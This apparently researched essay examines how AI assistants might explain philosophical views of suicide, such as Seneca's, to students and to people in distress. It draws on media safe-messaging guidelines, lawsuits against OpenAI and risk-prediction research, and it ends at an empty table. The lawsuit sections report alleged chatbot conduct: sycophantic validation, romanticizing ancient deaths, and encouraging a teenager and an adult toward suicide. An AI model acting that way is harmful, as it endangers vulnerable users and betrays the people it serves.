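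The trial would have to look for harm, and a result of "no significant difference" from a small sample would not rule it out. The researchers should decide beforehand how large an increase in harm would matter. They would need roughly 300 students per group to rule out a rise of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of the benefit in the trials of recovery stories. That is manageable for students in general, but the students who matter most are those who already have suicidal thoughts. If they are one in ten, a course would have to enroll about 3,000 students per group to include enough of them. Recruiting them directly would mean enrolling far fewer students.

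It would also be harder to justify. An ethics board might reasonably insist on starting with students who have had no recent suicidal thoughts, and on giving vulnerable students only the version with the recovery letter and the objection until early results are available. Clinicians would need to review answers promptly and contact anyone whose suicidal thoughts worsened. Trials of recovery stories have enrolled people with recent suicidal thoughts, so this kind of research is possible. The study could not measure deaths, and a reading assigned by a teacher and discussed in class may affect people differently from one they find and read alone.

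## Safe messaging guidelines and how far they apply to philosophy

No trial has tested how philosophical texts affect readers in distress, so the closest practical advice is what suicide researchers have written for journalists. The best-known example is the World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), which lists six dos and eight don'ts. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, who led many of the studies of news reports and recovery stories, co-led this version with Dan Reidenberg of an American prevention charity. It is mainly for journalists and editors, but also for anyone who speaks publicly about suicide. An assistant that explains Seneca to one student isn't clearly speaking in public, so whether it should follow a particular rule depends on the reason for the rule.

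### The WHO rules and their reasons

WHO is most concerned about descriptions of method, because they make it more likely that a vulnerable person will imitate the act. Details of a location can have a similar effect. An editor who still mentions a method should do so once, in general terms, and away from the headline and opening.

Journalists should also avoid romanticizing suicide or presenting it as a common reaction to life's troubles or "a viable solution to problems". WHO discourages "committed suicide", which suggests a crime, and "successful suicide", which suggests death was a good result. Blaming a death on one cause is inaccurate and may lead readers with the same trouble to identify with the person who died. Quoting a suicide note can have that effect too. When a celebrity dies by suicide, praise for the death may suggest that society honors suicide, so WHO recommends writing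 about the person's life and how the death hurt others.

Some of the rules limit how much attention a story attracts. Editors should keep suicide off the front page, avoid repeating the story, leave the word "suicide" out of headlines, and omit photographs and footage of the scene. Studies have linked heavy, prominent coverage to more imitation, and vulnerable readers may remember an image later, during their own crisis.

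The dos include telling readers where to find help, preferably at the start of the story. WHO recommends listing only a few services, since a long list can overwhelm people. Journalists should lead with facts instead of presenting myths and correcting them, because people tend to remember the myths. They should tell stories of coping without making the survivor a hero, because that could make recovery seem out of reach. They should take care with bereaved interviewees and look after their own wellbeing. WHO warns that flooding a community with stories about suicide can do harm even when the stories are meant to prevent suicide, so adding more prevention material doesn't necessarily make an assistant's answer safer.

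### Guidelines for young people, writers and teachers

*#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023) offers guidance for people aged 12 to 25 who talk to each other online about suicide and self-harm. It calls its tips guidelines, not rules, and tells readers to consider the context. It discourages calling suicide a sin or describing it as a solution, which includes saying that someone's suffering has ended. For one-to-one conversations, it suggests telling the person exactly what caused concern and letting them explain in their own words.

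A panel of young people and a panel of experts agreed on the 191 items in the guidelines, according to *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023). Orygen's *The Delphi Consensus Method* explains that, for the first edition, at least 80% of each panel had to rate an item essential or important for it to be included. This procedure shows what informed people agree on, but not whether following their advice prevents deaths.

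Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), from the British and Irish helpline charity, has much in common with the WHO resource but goes further by advising journalists not to present suicidal behavior as "an understandable response to a crisis or adversity" and to report suicide as a tragic waste and an avoidable loss. A philosopher who defends suicide in terminal illness disagrees with that description. Samaritans call the guidelines advisory and say they do not intend to limit press freedom.

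Samaritans' *Guidance for depictions of suicide and self-harm in literature* covers non-fiction as well as fiction, so in principle it covers philosophy books. According to its *Safe and informed*, the Society of Authors, a British writers' organization, helped to develop the guidance but had some apprehension about doing so, because the Society never tells writers what to write. In *Guidelines for writing about suicide or self-harm*, Morgan (2020) describes contributing as a children's author and insisting that Samaritans cite research for their warnings. Samaritans had to leave some studies out of the online version because those studies contained details that could put readers at risk. The guidance does cite the suicides that supposedly followed Goethe's *Werther*, though the historical evidence for them is poor.

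*How to Write About Suicide and Self-Harm* (Blackman, 2020) advises authors not to show a character achieving freedom or release through suicide. Seneca and Epictetus connect suicide with freedom, so an author who followed this advice strictly could hardly explain their views.

Guidance for dramatists also focuses on characters. Samaritans' *Guidance for covering suicide and self-harm in drama* warns that audiences can identify strongly with a suicidal character. The American Action Alliance's *National Recommendations for Depicting Suicide* suggests portraying ordinary people who support someone until a crisis passes. Seneca does this in Letter 78, where he credits his friends with helping him recover.

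Teachers are closer to an assistant's position, because they have to explain texts that were not chosen for being safe. The US-based Society for the Prevention of Teen Suicide reports that students with no personal experience of suicide generally discuss it without incident, while bereaved students may find it very upsetting. It recommends telling students at the start of the year that they can ask for a different assignment. It also recommends that teachers consider replacing the text or adding discussion of prevention if there has been a suicide in the school community within the past year. In England, the PSHE Association's *Is suicide prevention now on the curriculum?* advises against teaching about suicide in reaction to a death at the school.

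SPTS also suggests asking students which warning signs the characters missed and how the story could have ended differently. These questions suit Seneca's account of Marcellinus's death in Letter 77, but they presuppose that someone should have prevented it, and a philosophy class may want to debate that assumption.

### Evidence that guidelines work

Suicides in one public setting in Vienna rose from 1984 to mid-1987, while newspapers covered them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and began a campaign to change the reporting. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting. The Viennese Experience 1980-1996*, found that suicides and attempts in that setting fell by more than 80% from the first half of 1987 to the second. A later scoping review gives the numbers as 19 in the first half and 3 in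 the second. The numbers remained low for years afterwards.

Chance is a poor explanation, because if these 22 acts were independent and equally likely to happen in either half of the year, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. But the campaign began when the numbers were unusually high, and a wave that ended for some other reason would have looked similar. The same review notes that an earlier study of these suicides found no significant association between their clustering and media reports. The campaign is still the most likely explanation, because the fall came so soon after the reporting changed. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no comparable study of guidelines for reporting on a particular site, so nobody knows whether the result would be the same elsewhere.

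WHO also credits the guidelines with a 20% fall in Vienna's overall suicide rate. Sixteen fewer acts in half a year, some of them not fatal, could account for only part of such a fall in a city of about 1.5 million people. Either the new style of reporting prevented other suicides too, or something else was lowering the rate. For Austria as a whole, the estimated reduction was 81 suicides a year (95% confidence interval 13 to 149), mainly in the area where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. A uniform national trend would not produce that pattern, although regions can differ in other ways.

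*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, articles were 33% more likely to leave out the method (interval 15% to 53%) and 56% more likely to educate readers with accurate facts (30% to 88%). For example, if 45 in 100 articles left out the method before, about 60 would afterwards. All the studies compared reporting before and after the guidelines, so some of the improvement might have happened without them. Only three studies counted suicides, one from Austria and two from Canada, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

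Guidelines probably improve reporting and may prevent some suicides, but this evidence doesn't show which rules matter. The Vienna campaigners asked newspapers both to report less about suicide and to report it differently, so we can't infer from their success whether one sentence about Seneca's reasons for suicide would harm a reader.

### Which rules carry over

Researchers have already had to adapt the guidelines for assisted dying. *Media portrayals of assisted suicide before, during, and after legalization changes* used them to assess Austrian newspapers and found that both stigma and glorification were common. It described the guidelines as useful, but concluded that they needed changes and that assisted suicide might eventually need its own set. The guidelines also need changes for philosophy. The table below covers all 14 WHO rules. WHO combines romanticizing suicide and presenting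 it as a solution in one rule, but the table separates them because an assistant explaining Seneca can easily avoid the first but not the second.

| Rule for journalists | Does it apply to philosophy? | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method | Unchanged | Explain Seneca's argument without saying how anyone in his letters died |
| Leave out the location | Unchanged | Omit it even when it is well known from history |
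| Don't reduce a death to one cause | Unchanged | Avoid explaining Améry's death by his book |
| Don't sensationalize or romanticize suicide | Unchanged | Report that Seneca admired a death without joining in |
| Take care with celebrity deaths | Unchanged | Discuss a philosopher's work without treating the death as its high point |
| Educate with accurate facts | Unchanged | Describe depression and recovery correctly, since arguments about rational suicide depend on them |
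| Don't present suicide as a viable solution | Adapt | Attribute the view, state its conditions and give the best objections |
| Say where to find help | Adapt | Mention help where it fits the conversation, and keep it short |
| Tell stories of coping | Adapt | Include Seneca's recovery as part of his view, not all of it |
| Leave out suicide notes | Adapt | Summarize the argument of a philosopher's last writings without quoting a farewell |
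| Avoid prominence and repetition | Mostly loses its purpose | Answer the question, but don't keep returning to suicide unprompted |
| Keep sensational language and the word "suicide" out of headlines | Mostly loses its purpose | Use the word plainly in a heading, since a student needs it to follow the topic |
| Avoid photographs, footage and links | Mostly loses its purpose | Link to a scholarly text if useful, but never to material about methods |
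| Take care when interviewing bereaved people | Loses its original purpose | Respond kindly if a user mentions a loss |
| Look after journalists' wellbeing | Loses its purpose | Nothing |

The rules about language also affect how an assistant presents arguments against suicide. An assistant can follow Thorn and colleagues by not calling suicide a sin in its own words, but it cannot explain Aquinas without saying that he thought it was one. Someone who has lost a relative to suicide may find Aquinas more painful to read than Seneca. If an assistant carefully attributes Seneca's view but states the religious condemnation as though it were settled, it applies the guidelines to only one side of the debate.

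### Stating Seneca's view

Seneca thought that suicide could be right, and an accurate account has to include this. Attributing the view to him arguably satisfies the wording of the WHO rule, since describing a belief is different from recommending it. But in journalism attribution is not enough. Samaritans discourage quoting suicide notes and witnesses, even though readers know who is speaking, because the content can still increase the risk of imitation. Attribution could even make the argument more persuasive, since a despairing reader may respect Seneca more than a chatbot.

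Seneca's own cautions, such as his warning against the lust for death and his account of his recovery, help more because they change what the reader learns. A student needs them anyway. For a reader in distress, the recovery is also an example of coping, although his line about the bravery of living is close to the heroic tone that WHO discourages. But Seneca still permits suicide within limits, and someone in despair might even find a cautious defense of it more convincing than a reckless one.

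Unlike the restraints, the best objections give readers a reason to doubt the argument itself. Brandt's point that depression distorts people's view of their future is a serious objection to the Stoic weighing of whether to go on living, and it is the one a despairing reader most needs to hear. It applies much less to a calm person who is dying.

Seneca's use of "freedom" is a harder case. He and Epictetus partly meant freedom from fear, which an assistant can explain accurately without portraying death as a relief. But Seneca also thought that death could release a person from suffering, and a full account of Letter 70 has to include that view at least once.

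Some conflict therefore remains, because an honest answer leaves open the possibility that Seneca was right about some people, even when it attributes his view carefully and includes the restraints and the objections. If the rule prohibited that, nobody could teach the subject.

The conflict is limited, though, because prevention experts and defenders of suicide mostly have different people in mind. Niederkrotenthaler and Reidenberg, in *Suicide and The Role of The Media*, encourage people to see suicide as a short-term crisis they can recover from. A decision made in such a crisis also fails the Stoics' own test, whereas the strongest philosophical case concerns someone near death. An answer that explains this difference respects the purpose of the WHO rule without misreporting Seneca. It may still fail a reader in crisis who wrongly believes their suffering can never be relieved, and no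 wording can rule out that risk.

Safe messaging guidelines can justify an assistant saying less about Seneca, or saying it later, but not saying something false. The assistant can leave out how Marcellinus died without misleading the student about the argument. If it said that Seneca opposed suicide, the student would discover the error on reading Letter 70 and would then have less reason to trust the assistant about anything else, including where to find help.

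### Free inquiry and prevention

In 2015 the British exam board AQA dropped suicide from its A-level sociology syllabus, and with it Durkheim's *Suicide*, a founding work of the discipline. Furedi, in *Teachers should sensitively teach difficult topics such as suicide*, was incredulous and worried that schools and universities were too ready to shield students from unpleasant subjects. Duong-Pedica (2015) argued that it is naïve to suppose young people have never encountered the idea of suicide, and that refusing to discuss it in class marginalizes students who have experience of it. She wanted teachers to work out with students how to teach the topic sensitively.

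The objection is stronger for philosophy, because philosophy students have to examine whether suicide is ever right, while sociologists can study suicide rates without deciding that question. A student who has heard only the case against suicide cannot know whether it answers the best arguments on the other side. Even in journalism, editors keep some discretion. HoldtheFrontPage's *‘Don’t splash on suicides’, mental health charity urges editors* reports that the British press regulator IPSO circulated Samaritans' advice but distanced itself from the guidance on how prominently to place stories.

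People who work in suicide prevention can reply that their guidelines don't forbid discussing suicide. Samaritans say they do not want to deter writers from covering it, and Blackman, a novelist, thinks the advice helps writers portray it more truthfully. Prevention workers can add that a seminar teacher may notice when a student is struggling, and that a death, unlike a cautious paragraph, is irreversible.

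This reply is convincing about describing methods and glamorizing suicide, because a student of Stoic ethics loses nothing when these are left out. It is less convincing about the argument itself. Researchers have not shown that explaining a philosophical defense of suicide increases risk, whereas a student who never hears the defense cannot evaluate it. The free-inquiry objection is weakest when the reader is in crisis, because that person, unlike a student with an essay due tomorrow, loses little if the discussion of Seneca waits a week.

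## How a conversation differs from a published text

Two Stoic stories about suicide are about conversations. Epictetus talked a friend out of ending his life, while another Stoic told the sick Marcellinus that living is no great matter. Both Stoics believed that suicide is sometimes right, but they treated the person they were talking to differently.

A published text such as Seneca's Letter 70 is the same for a student with an essay due and for someone in despair, and neither can ask Seneca what he would say about their own case. An AI assistant writes a new answer for each of them and can keep answering for months.

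### What changes when the text answers

An assistant bases each reply on what the user has already written in the conversation, and some products also store details from earlier conversations. This mostly helps students, who can ask for an example if the Stoic idea of natural advantages makes no sense the first time, and then dispute it. But a sycophantic assistant can also adapt its replies until the argument is one-sided. If a despairing user dismisses Seneca's letters about staying alive for other people, the assistant may stop mentioning them, whereas a despairing reader who works through the published collection will eventually reach those letters, whether or not they want to.

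Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specializes in suicide prevention, asked ChatGPT how it might reply to someone who felt worthless, unlovable and a burden on others (*Chatbots and Suicide*, Speaking of Suicide, 2025). Its sample reply included the words "you must feel like such a burden". The example shows how sympathy can confirm a belief that someone ought to question, though one hypothetical answer can't show how often this happens.

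In a conversation, an assistant can also apply an argument to the user's own life. Hume wrote that a person's death may deserve praise when their life burdens others, but he did not tell any particular reader that this was true of them. Readers have to draw that conclusion themselves, and some will hesitate. An assistant can draw it for them, using what they have said about their family, illness or debts. These true details may make the weakest step in the argument look like the best supported.

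*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with novels and video games. It notes that a novel has natural stopping points, where readers can think about it and leave its mood behind, while a chatbot is available at any hour and has no end. Over several months, an idea that a user first tried out as a hypothesis can become a premise that goes unchallenged, whereas in a seminar another student would probably have objected.

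In a long exchange, an assistant may also become a mentor. A mentor has to guard against a pupil taking a lesson too far, as Seneca did when he warned Lucilius about the attraction of death as well as the fear of it. An assistant can gain a teenager's trust even though it has access only to what the teenager types. A sycophantic mentor is more dangerous than a sycophantic stranger because a pupil may mistake the mentor's agreement for considered approval.

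### Why people heed a chatbot

Most users know that a chatbot is a computer program, yet its words can affect them strongly. Voinea and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. Walton held that people engage with novels much as children play make-believe, using props that direct what they imagine. In a game of doctors, a cup can be a stethoscope. The text of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* is a prop that makes it true within the story that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy. Readers can feel real distress for Myshkin without believing that he exists.

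On this account, a chatbot's text is also a prop, but one that responds to the user. The user and the chatbot build the fictional world together, and the user can bring in parts of their real life. One woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend said she did not believe he was real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real". The theory explains how people can be deeply attached to a chatbot without being deluded about what it is.

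Voinea and colleagues add that companies make the fiction "leaky", with a weak boundary between it and real life. Chatbots recall earlier conversations, imitate empathy, flatter users and comment on real events, all in a window that looks like the one people use to message their friends. Constant agreement makes it easier to imagine that a caring person is on the other side.

The theory fits companion chatbots better than it fits a discussion of Marcus Aurelius. Someone who asks an assistant what the Stoics believed wants a true answer and isn't pretending. They may also find an argument convincing no matter who presents it, as readers of Hume do. Make-believe can explain why a user trusts an imagined mentor, which may lower their guard, but not why they accept a particular conclusion. Voinea and colleagues rely on users' accounts and news reports, and nobody has measured how much of a chatbot's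 influence comes from make-believe.

Voinea and colleagues argue that people are responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent. This argument doesn't depend on the theory of fiction. Once Goethe had published *Werther*, he could not see who was reading it or change the copies already sold. An AI company has less control than a novelist over each sentence, but it can monitor conversations and update the model while people are using it. When Replika's companion chatbots sexually harassed users, for example, the company reduced their capacity for erotic role-play. Voinea and colleagues conclude that AI companies bear more responsibility than authors do, though they admit that monitoring often misreads sarcasm and context, and that nobody can foresee every harm. A company can foresee that some users who ask about Stoic deaths will be suicidal,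 even if it can't tell which ones.

### The Habib lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 14 October 2026 accused OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of contributing to the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists it among thirteen complaints against the company in two days, eight of them from state attorneys general.

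The most detailed account of the allegations is Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Mathias began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. According to the lawsuit, the conversations changed after he mentioned reading a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic. ChatGPT allegedly acted as a philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas he had not asked about, and produced "dark philosophical statements" meant to keep him engaged. In late March 2026, according to the lawsuit, he expressed suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should end his life. ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and it allegedly romanticized the deaths of ancient figures such as Seneca. He later made a request that showed he expected to die, and ChatGPT allegedly complied.

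Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the two organizations representing the family, says in a press release that ChatGPT convinced Mathias that life was suffering and death was freedom. If so, ChatGPT taught him something other than Stoicism. The Stoics thought a person could be happy in very hard circumstances, and they did not accept misery as a reason to die. Someone reading Marcus Aurelius could check a claim about him against the text. A 15-year-old in a long conversation that started with a book may not notice when the ideas no longer come from it.

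His father, Charbel Habib, says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. This is weak evidence of anything sinister, because *eudaimonia* is the ordinary Greek term for a flourishing life and a good tutor would use it often. The allegation about Seneca is more serious. A history book might describe Seneca's death admiringly without much risk to most readers, but doing so is indefensible in a conversation with a child who has asked whether to end his life.

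On the family's side, Charbel Habib describes "a few conversations" over three months, while Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the family, describes months of philosophical conversations. Both accounts could be accurate, but a court would need the full, dated transcripts to know how much philosophy Mathias discussed and who raised it.

His age also matters. The Lebanese broadcaster LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته* ("Mathias Habib's family sues OpenAI, accusing it of causing his death") reports the family's claim that ChatGPT knew he was a minor and did not intervene. Freedenthal recounts that in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with users under 18, and that it would notify parents or authorities when a young user disclosed suicidal thoughts. If OpenAI's systems had identified Mathias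 as a minor, the family could argue that the company had recognized the danger and failed to apply its own protections.

### OpenAI's position and the coordinated cases

In other cases, OpenAI has responded to claims similar to the Habib family's. In November 2025 it denied in court that it was to blame for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, according to Youboox's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (2025). When Florida sued in June 2026, a spokesperson called losing a child "the most devastating tragedy that can happen to a family" and said that minors need significant protection, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026).

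California is handling many of these lawsuits together, so that one judge can deal with the evidence and legal questions they share. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported an order coordinating the first 13 at the end of January. Focal News reported that by 1 December Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, including the Habib case.

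Sycophancy is a common theme in the litigation. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). The eight states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. But the states' main charge, Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so the states could presumably win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which makes their task easier than the Habib family's.

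### What a court would have to decide

There is no doubt that the lawsuit exists and that a 15-year-old died. Complete transcripts can largely settle what ChatGPT wrote, but it is much harder to establish whether those words contributed to his death.

California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The family therefore wouldn't have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause, a claim that would conflict with what researchers know about suicide. But if Mathias would have died anyway, the conduct was not a substantial factor.

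The lawyers suggest that the conversations created Mathias's despair. They describe him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. That is relevant, but investigators can miss distress that a teenager has hidden. In one study that Freedenthal cites, half of those who died had said during their last week that they were not thinking about suicide. Mathias might already have been in distress when he turned to dark philosophy, with ChatGPT following his lead. Surveys of people who find suicide acceptable have the same problem, since distress can come before the belief. Transcripts could help where surveys can't, because they show the order in which ideas appeared and whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced them.

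The allegations about late March don't depend on how his despair began. If a child asked whether to end his life and ChatGPT kept romanticizing ancient deaths, that was a serious failure, even if every earlier exchange had been a good philosophy lesson. This seems to be the family's strongest claim about fault. To prove causation, the family would still have to persuade a court that a better response, or an alert to someone who could help, would probably have made a difference.

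A judge also has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law and its stricter standards. The families say that design choices, such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety, are product defects. A court would also need to know which model Mathias used, because the lawyers say the coordinated litigation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's default in August 2025.

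Courts have already considered whether a chatbot resembles a published work. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her teenage son died by suicide. The company compared her case to a 1980s case in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's death and lost. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let Garcia's product liability and wrongful death claims proceed in May 2025. Conway was not prepared to rule that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment would protect. The ruling was early and doesn't bind California's courts. The comparison with a song is weak in one respect, because Osbourne's recording was the same for every listener and could not respond to one who said he wanted to die.

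### The Gray lawsuit

Stephanie Gray's lawsuit, filed in Los Angeles in 2026, concerns a bedtime story that contains no argument about suicide. Her son Austin, who was in his early 40s, died by suicide in November 2025. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide* reports her allegation that ChatGPT reinterpreted the story, his favorite childhood book, as a nihilistic philosophy that romanticized suicide. She says he had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, that the two had names for each other, and that it encouraged him toward suicide even after he told it he did not want to die.

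If her account is accurate, no list of dangerous books would have protected him, because the danger came from the interpretation and from his trust in its source. The warning signs were easier to see than in the Habib case, but causation may be harder to prove. Austin Gray was in therapy, taking medication and struggling with the end of a long relationship. Those facts could make harm more foreseeable if he told ChatGPT about them, but they also give a court other possible causes to consider.

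### People who say a chatbot helped

The features that worry the families can also help people. Freedenthal describes a woman who had decided to die and told ChatGPT her reasons. It disputed them one by one, drawing on what she had shared in earlier conversations, and she credits it with saving her life. Epictetus brought roughly the same personal knowledge and willingness to disagree to the conversation with his friend. Other users told Freedenthal that they could talk openly because ChatGPT would not call the police, or that they valued it because it was free and available all day.

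In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. About 3%, or 30 people, reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. They mentioned this while answering questions about other topics, which makes it less likely that the survey prompted the answer. Other students may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

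But the survey covered only people who were using Replika, so it could not include anyone who had died and would miss many people who had stopped because the chatbot made them feel worse. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 30 would otherwise have attempted suicide or found help elsewhere. Replika was also a companion chatbot that used a much older model, and the study did not examine conversations about philosophy. The finding is a good reason to take the benefits seriously, but it doesn't show how common they are.

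A smaller survey that Freedenthal cites has similar limits. It asked almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a general-purpose chatbot whether doing so had improved their mental health or wellbeing. Two-thirds said yes, nearly a third chose "maybe" or "it is complicated", and seven people (2.9%) said no. Freedenthal is struck by how few said no, but some of those who chose "maybe" or "it is complicated" may have been both helped and harmed.

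Someone who says that ChatGPT prevented their suicide attempt and a family who says that it caused a death are both making a claim about what would have happened without the conversation. The person who survived at least knows their own state of mind, though people can misjudge what helped them.

Counting known cases can't settle the matter either. Freedenthal reports that by December 2025 the public record linked 11 suicides to chatbot use, while about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Even at the average American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000, a group of that size would have around 170 suicides a year, and people who disclose such plans are at much higher risk than average. Many users will therefore die by suicide whether or not chatbots do any harm, and most of those deaths will never become public cases.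 Similarly, Freedenthal notes that about 10% of Americans who die by suicide saw a mental health professional in the previous week, which doesn't show that the professional did anything wrong. But such figures don't excuse a therapist or chatbot that encouraged someone to die.

Clinicians disagree about what people should do in the meantime. The psychiatrist Allen Frances thinks suicidal patients should not use chatbots at all, because a chatbot's tendency to validate can strengthen self-destructive thoughts. Freedenthal would rather people talk to ChatGPT than to nobody, if developers can train it not to encourage or assist suicide. Stephanie Gray asks the court to make OpenAI end a conversation automatically whenever suicide or self-harm comes up. That might have interrupted her son's conversations, but it would also have cut off the woman who told ChatGPT her reasons for dying, before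 ChatGPT could dispute any of them.

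## Telling study from distress

Unless an assistant ends every conversation about suicide, as Stephanie Gray asks, it has to tell a student of Seneca from a person in despair. It can judge only from the user's words and a few facts about the account and the product.

### What an assistant can observe

A user who asks how Seneca differs from Epictetus is probably doing coursework, but one who asks whether Seneca would think their own life had gone on long enough is asking about themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz list increased use of personal pronouns among the linguistic markers of suicide risk, so an assistant should notice when a user shifts from "Seneca" to "I". That shift alone is weak evidence, because students write "I" whenever they disagree with a philosopher, and teachers encourage them to test arguments against their own lives. A shift from reasons to practical details is more serious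 because a philosophy student doesn't need those details, though many people in danger will never ask for them.

Users may also express hopelessness, or say that they are a burden or don't belong anywhere. The interpersonal theory of suicide holds that the last two feelings together can lead to a desire to die. But someone writing an essay on Hume is likely to use the word "burden", and many people who are not in immediate danger worry about being one. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had gone to AI for comfort or advice. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people.

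Earlier messages can change what a question means. If someone writes that nothing matters and then asks about Seneca, an assistant will find it harder to recognize possible distress when the first message was in yesterday's chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. In the company's own tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. Even an accurate note can be out of date, because someone who was in crisis in March may just be writing an essay in April.

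Signs of age include a stated birthday or a mention of homework. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company moves users to a teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates they are under 18. Age is a better guide to how much protection a person needs than to whether they are in danger. *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) notes that many studies of demographic factors found weak or non-significant effects.

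The product also offers a clue, since people presumably bring more coursework to a university's study tool and more loneliness to a companion app. But a lonely student may confide in the study tool because it is already open. A flag from Anthropic's classifier may only mean that someone is writing a short story, since the company says the classifier flags fictional scenarios centered on suicide as well as possible suicidal ideation.

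### What clinical research says about prediction

Psychologists have spent decades trying to predict suicide from signs like these, with disappointing results. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) combined 365 studies that followed people over time. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and no category of risk factor did much better than the others. Franklin and Ribeiro, who worked on the paper, explain that hundreds of characteristics predict suicidal thoughts and behavior this weakly.

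*Depression and hopelessness as risk factors for suicide ideation, attempts and death*, by Ribeiro, Huang and colleagues, notes that earlier studies disagreed about how much hopelessness matters as a warning sign. Even a direct statement of suicidal thoughts is not decisive. Mad in America's *Meta-Analysis Finds Asking About Suicidal Thoughts Does Not Predict Suicide* describes an analysis of 70 studies, led by Catherine McHugh, which found only a weak association between reported suicidal ideation and later suicide.

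Algorithms that combine many signs have not solved the problem. Spittal, Guo and colleagues reviewed 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. Scimex's *Algorithms aren't very good at identifying people at high risk of suicide* reports that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to help first, and did no better than older risk assessment tools. However, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues call the potential role of such models "debated" in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*.

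Most of this research tries to predict attempts and deaths months or years ahead, whereas an assistant only has to notice whether someone is in distress now. The research is still a reason not to give each user a risk score and relax when the score is low. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that someone labeled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never expressed, and that someone labeled high-risk may no longer be in crisis and may suffer from an intervention they don't need.

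### How many askers are in danger

To judge what a sign means, an assistant needs some idea of how many of the people who ask are in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first estimate amounts to 1.2 million people a week, the figure Freedenthal mentions.

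OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially as its methods improved, but it does not seem to have published a newer share. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share was still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people. Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing 0.15% in November.

OpenAI's figure for people who give explicit signs of being in danger covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, and the share among those who ask about the philosophy of suicide could be very different. People who are thinking about suicide are probably more likely than others to ask what philosophers say about it, which would raise the share. Assigned reading lowers it by bringing in whole classes of students who did not choose the topic. The figure also leaves out people who are in danger but give no explicit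 sign.

The following example assumes that 2% of users who ask about the philosophy of suicide show explicit signs, because nobody has published the real number. The share would be about 2% if users with explicit signs were about 14 times as likely as other users to ask.

### What a flag means

Suppose 10,000 people ask about the philosophy of suicide and 2% of them, or 200, are in danger. A classifier that catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 would flag 180 people who are in danger and 490 who are not. Nearly three in four flags would be false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point about rare diseases, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

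This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. Before the flag, the odds of danger are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. People in danger are 18 times as likely as others to receive a flag (90% divided by 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 49, which is again about 27%. The same classifier gives very different results when danger is more or less common:

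| Share in danger among all askers | Share in danger among those flagged | Share in danger among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|
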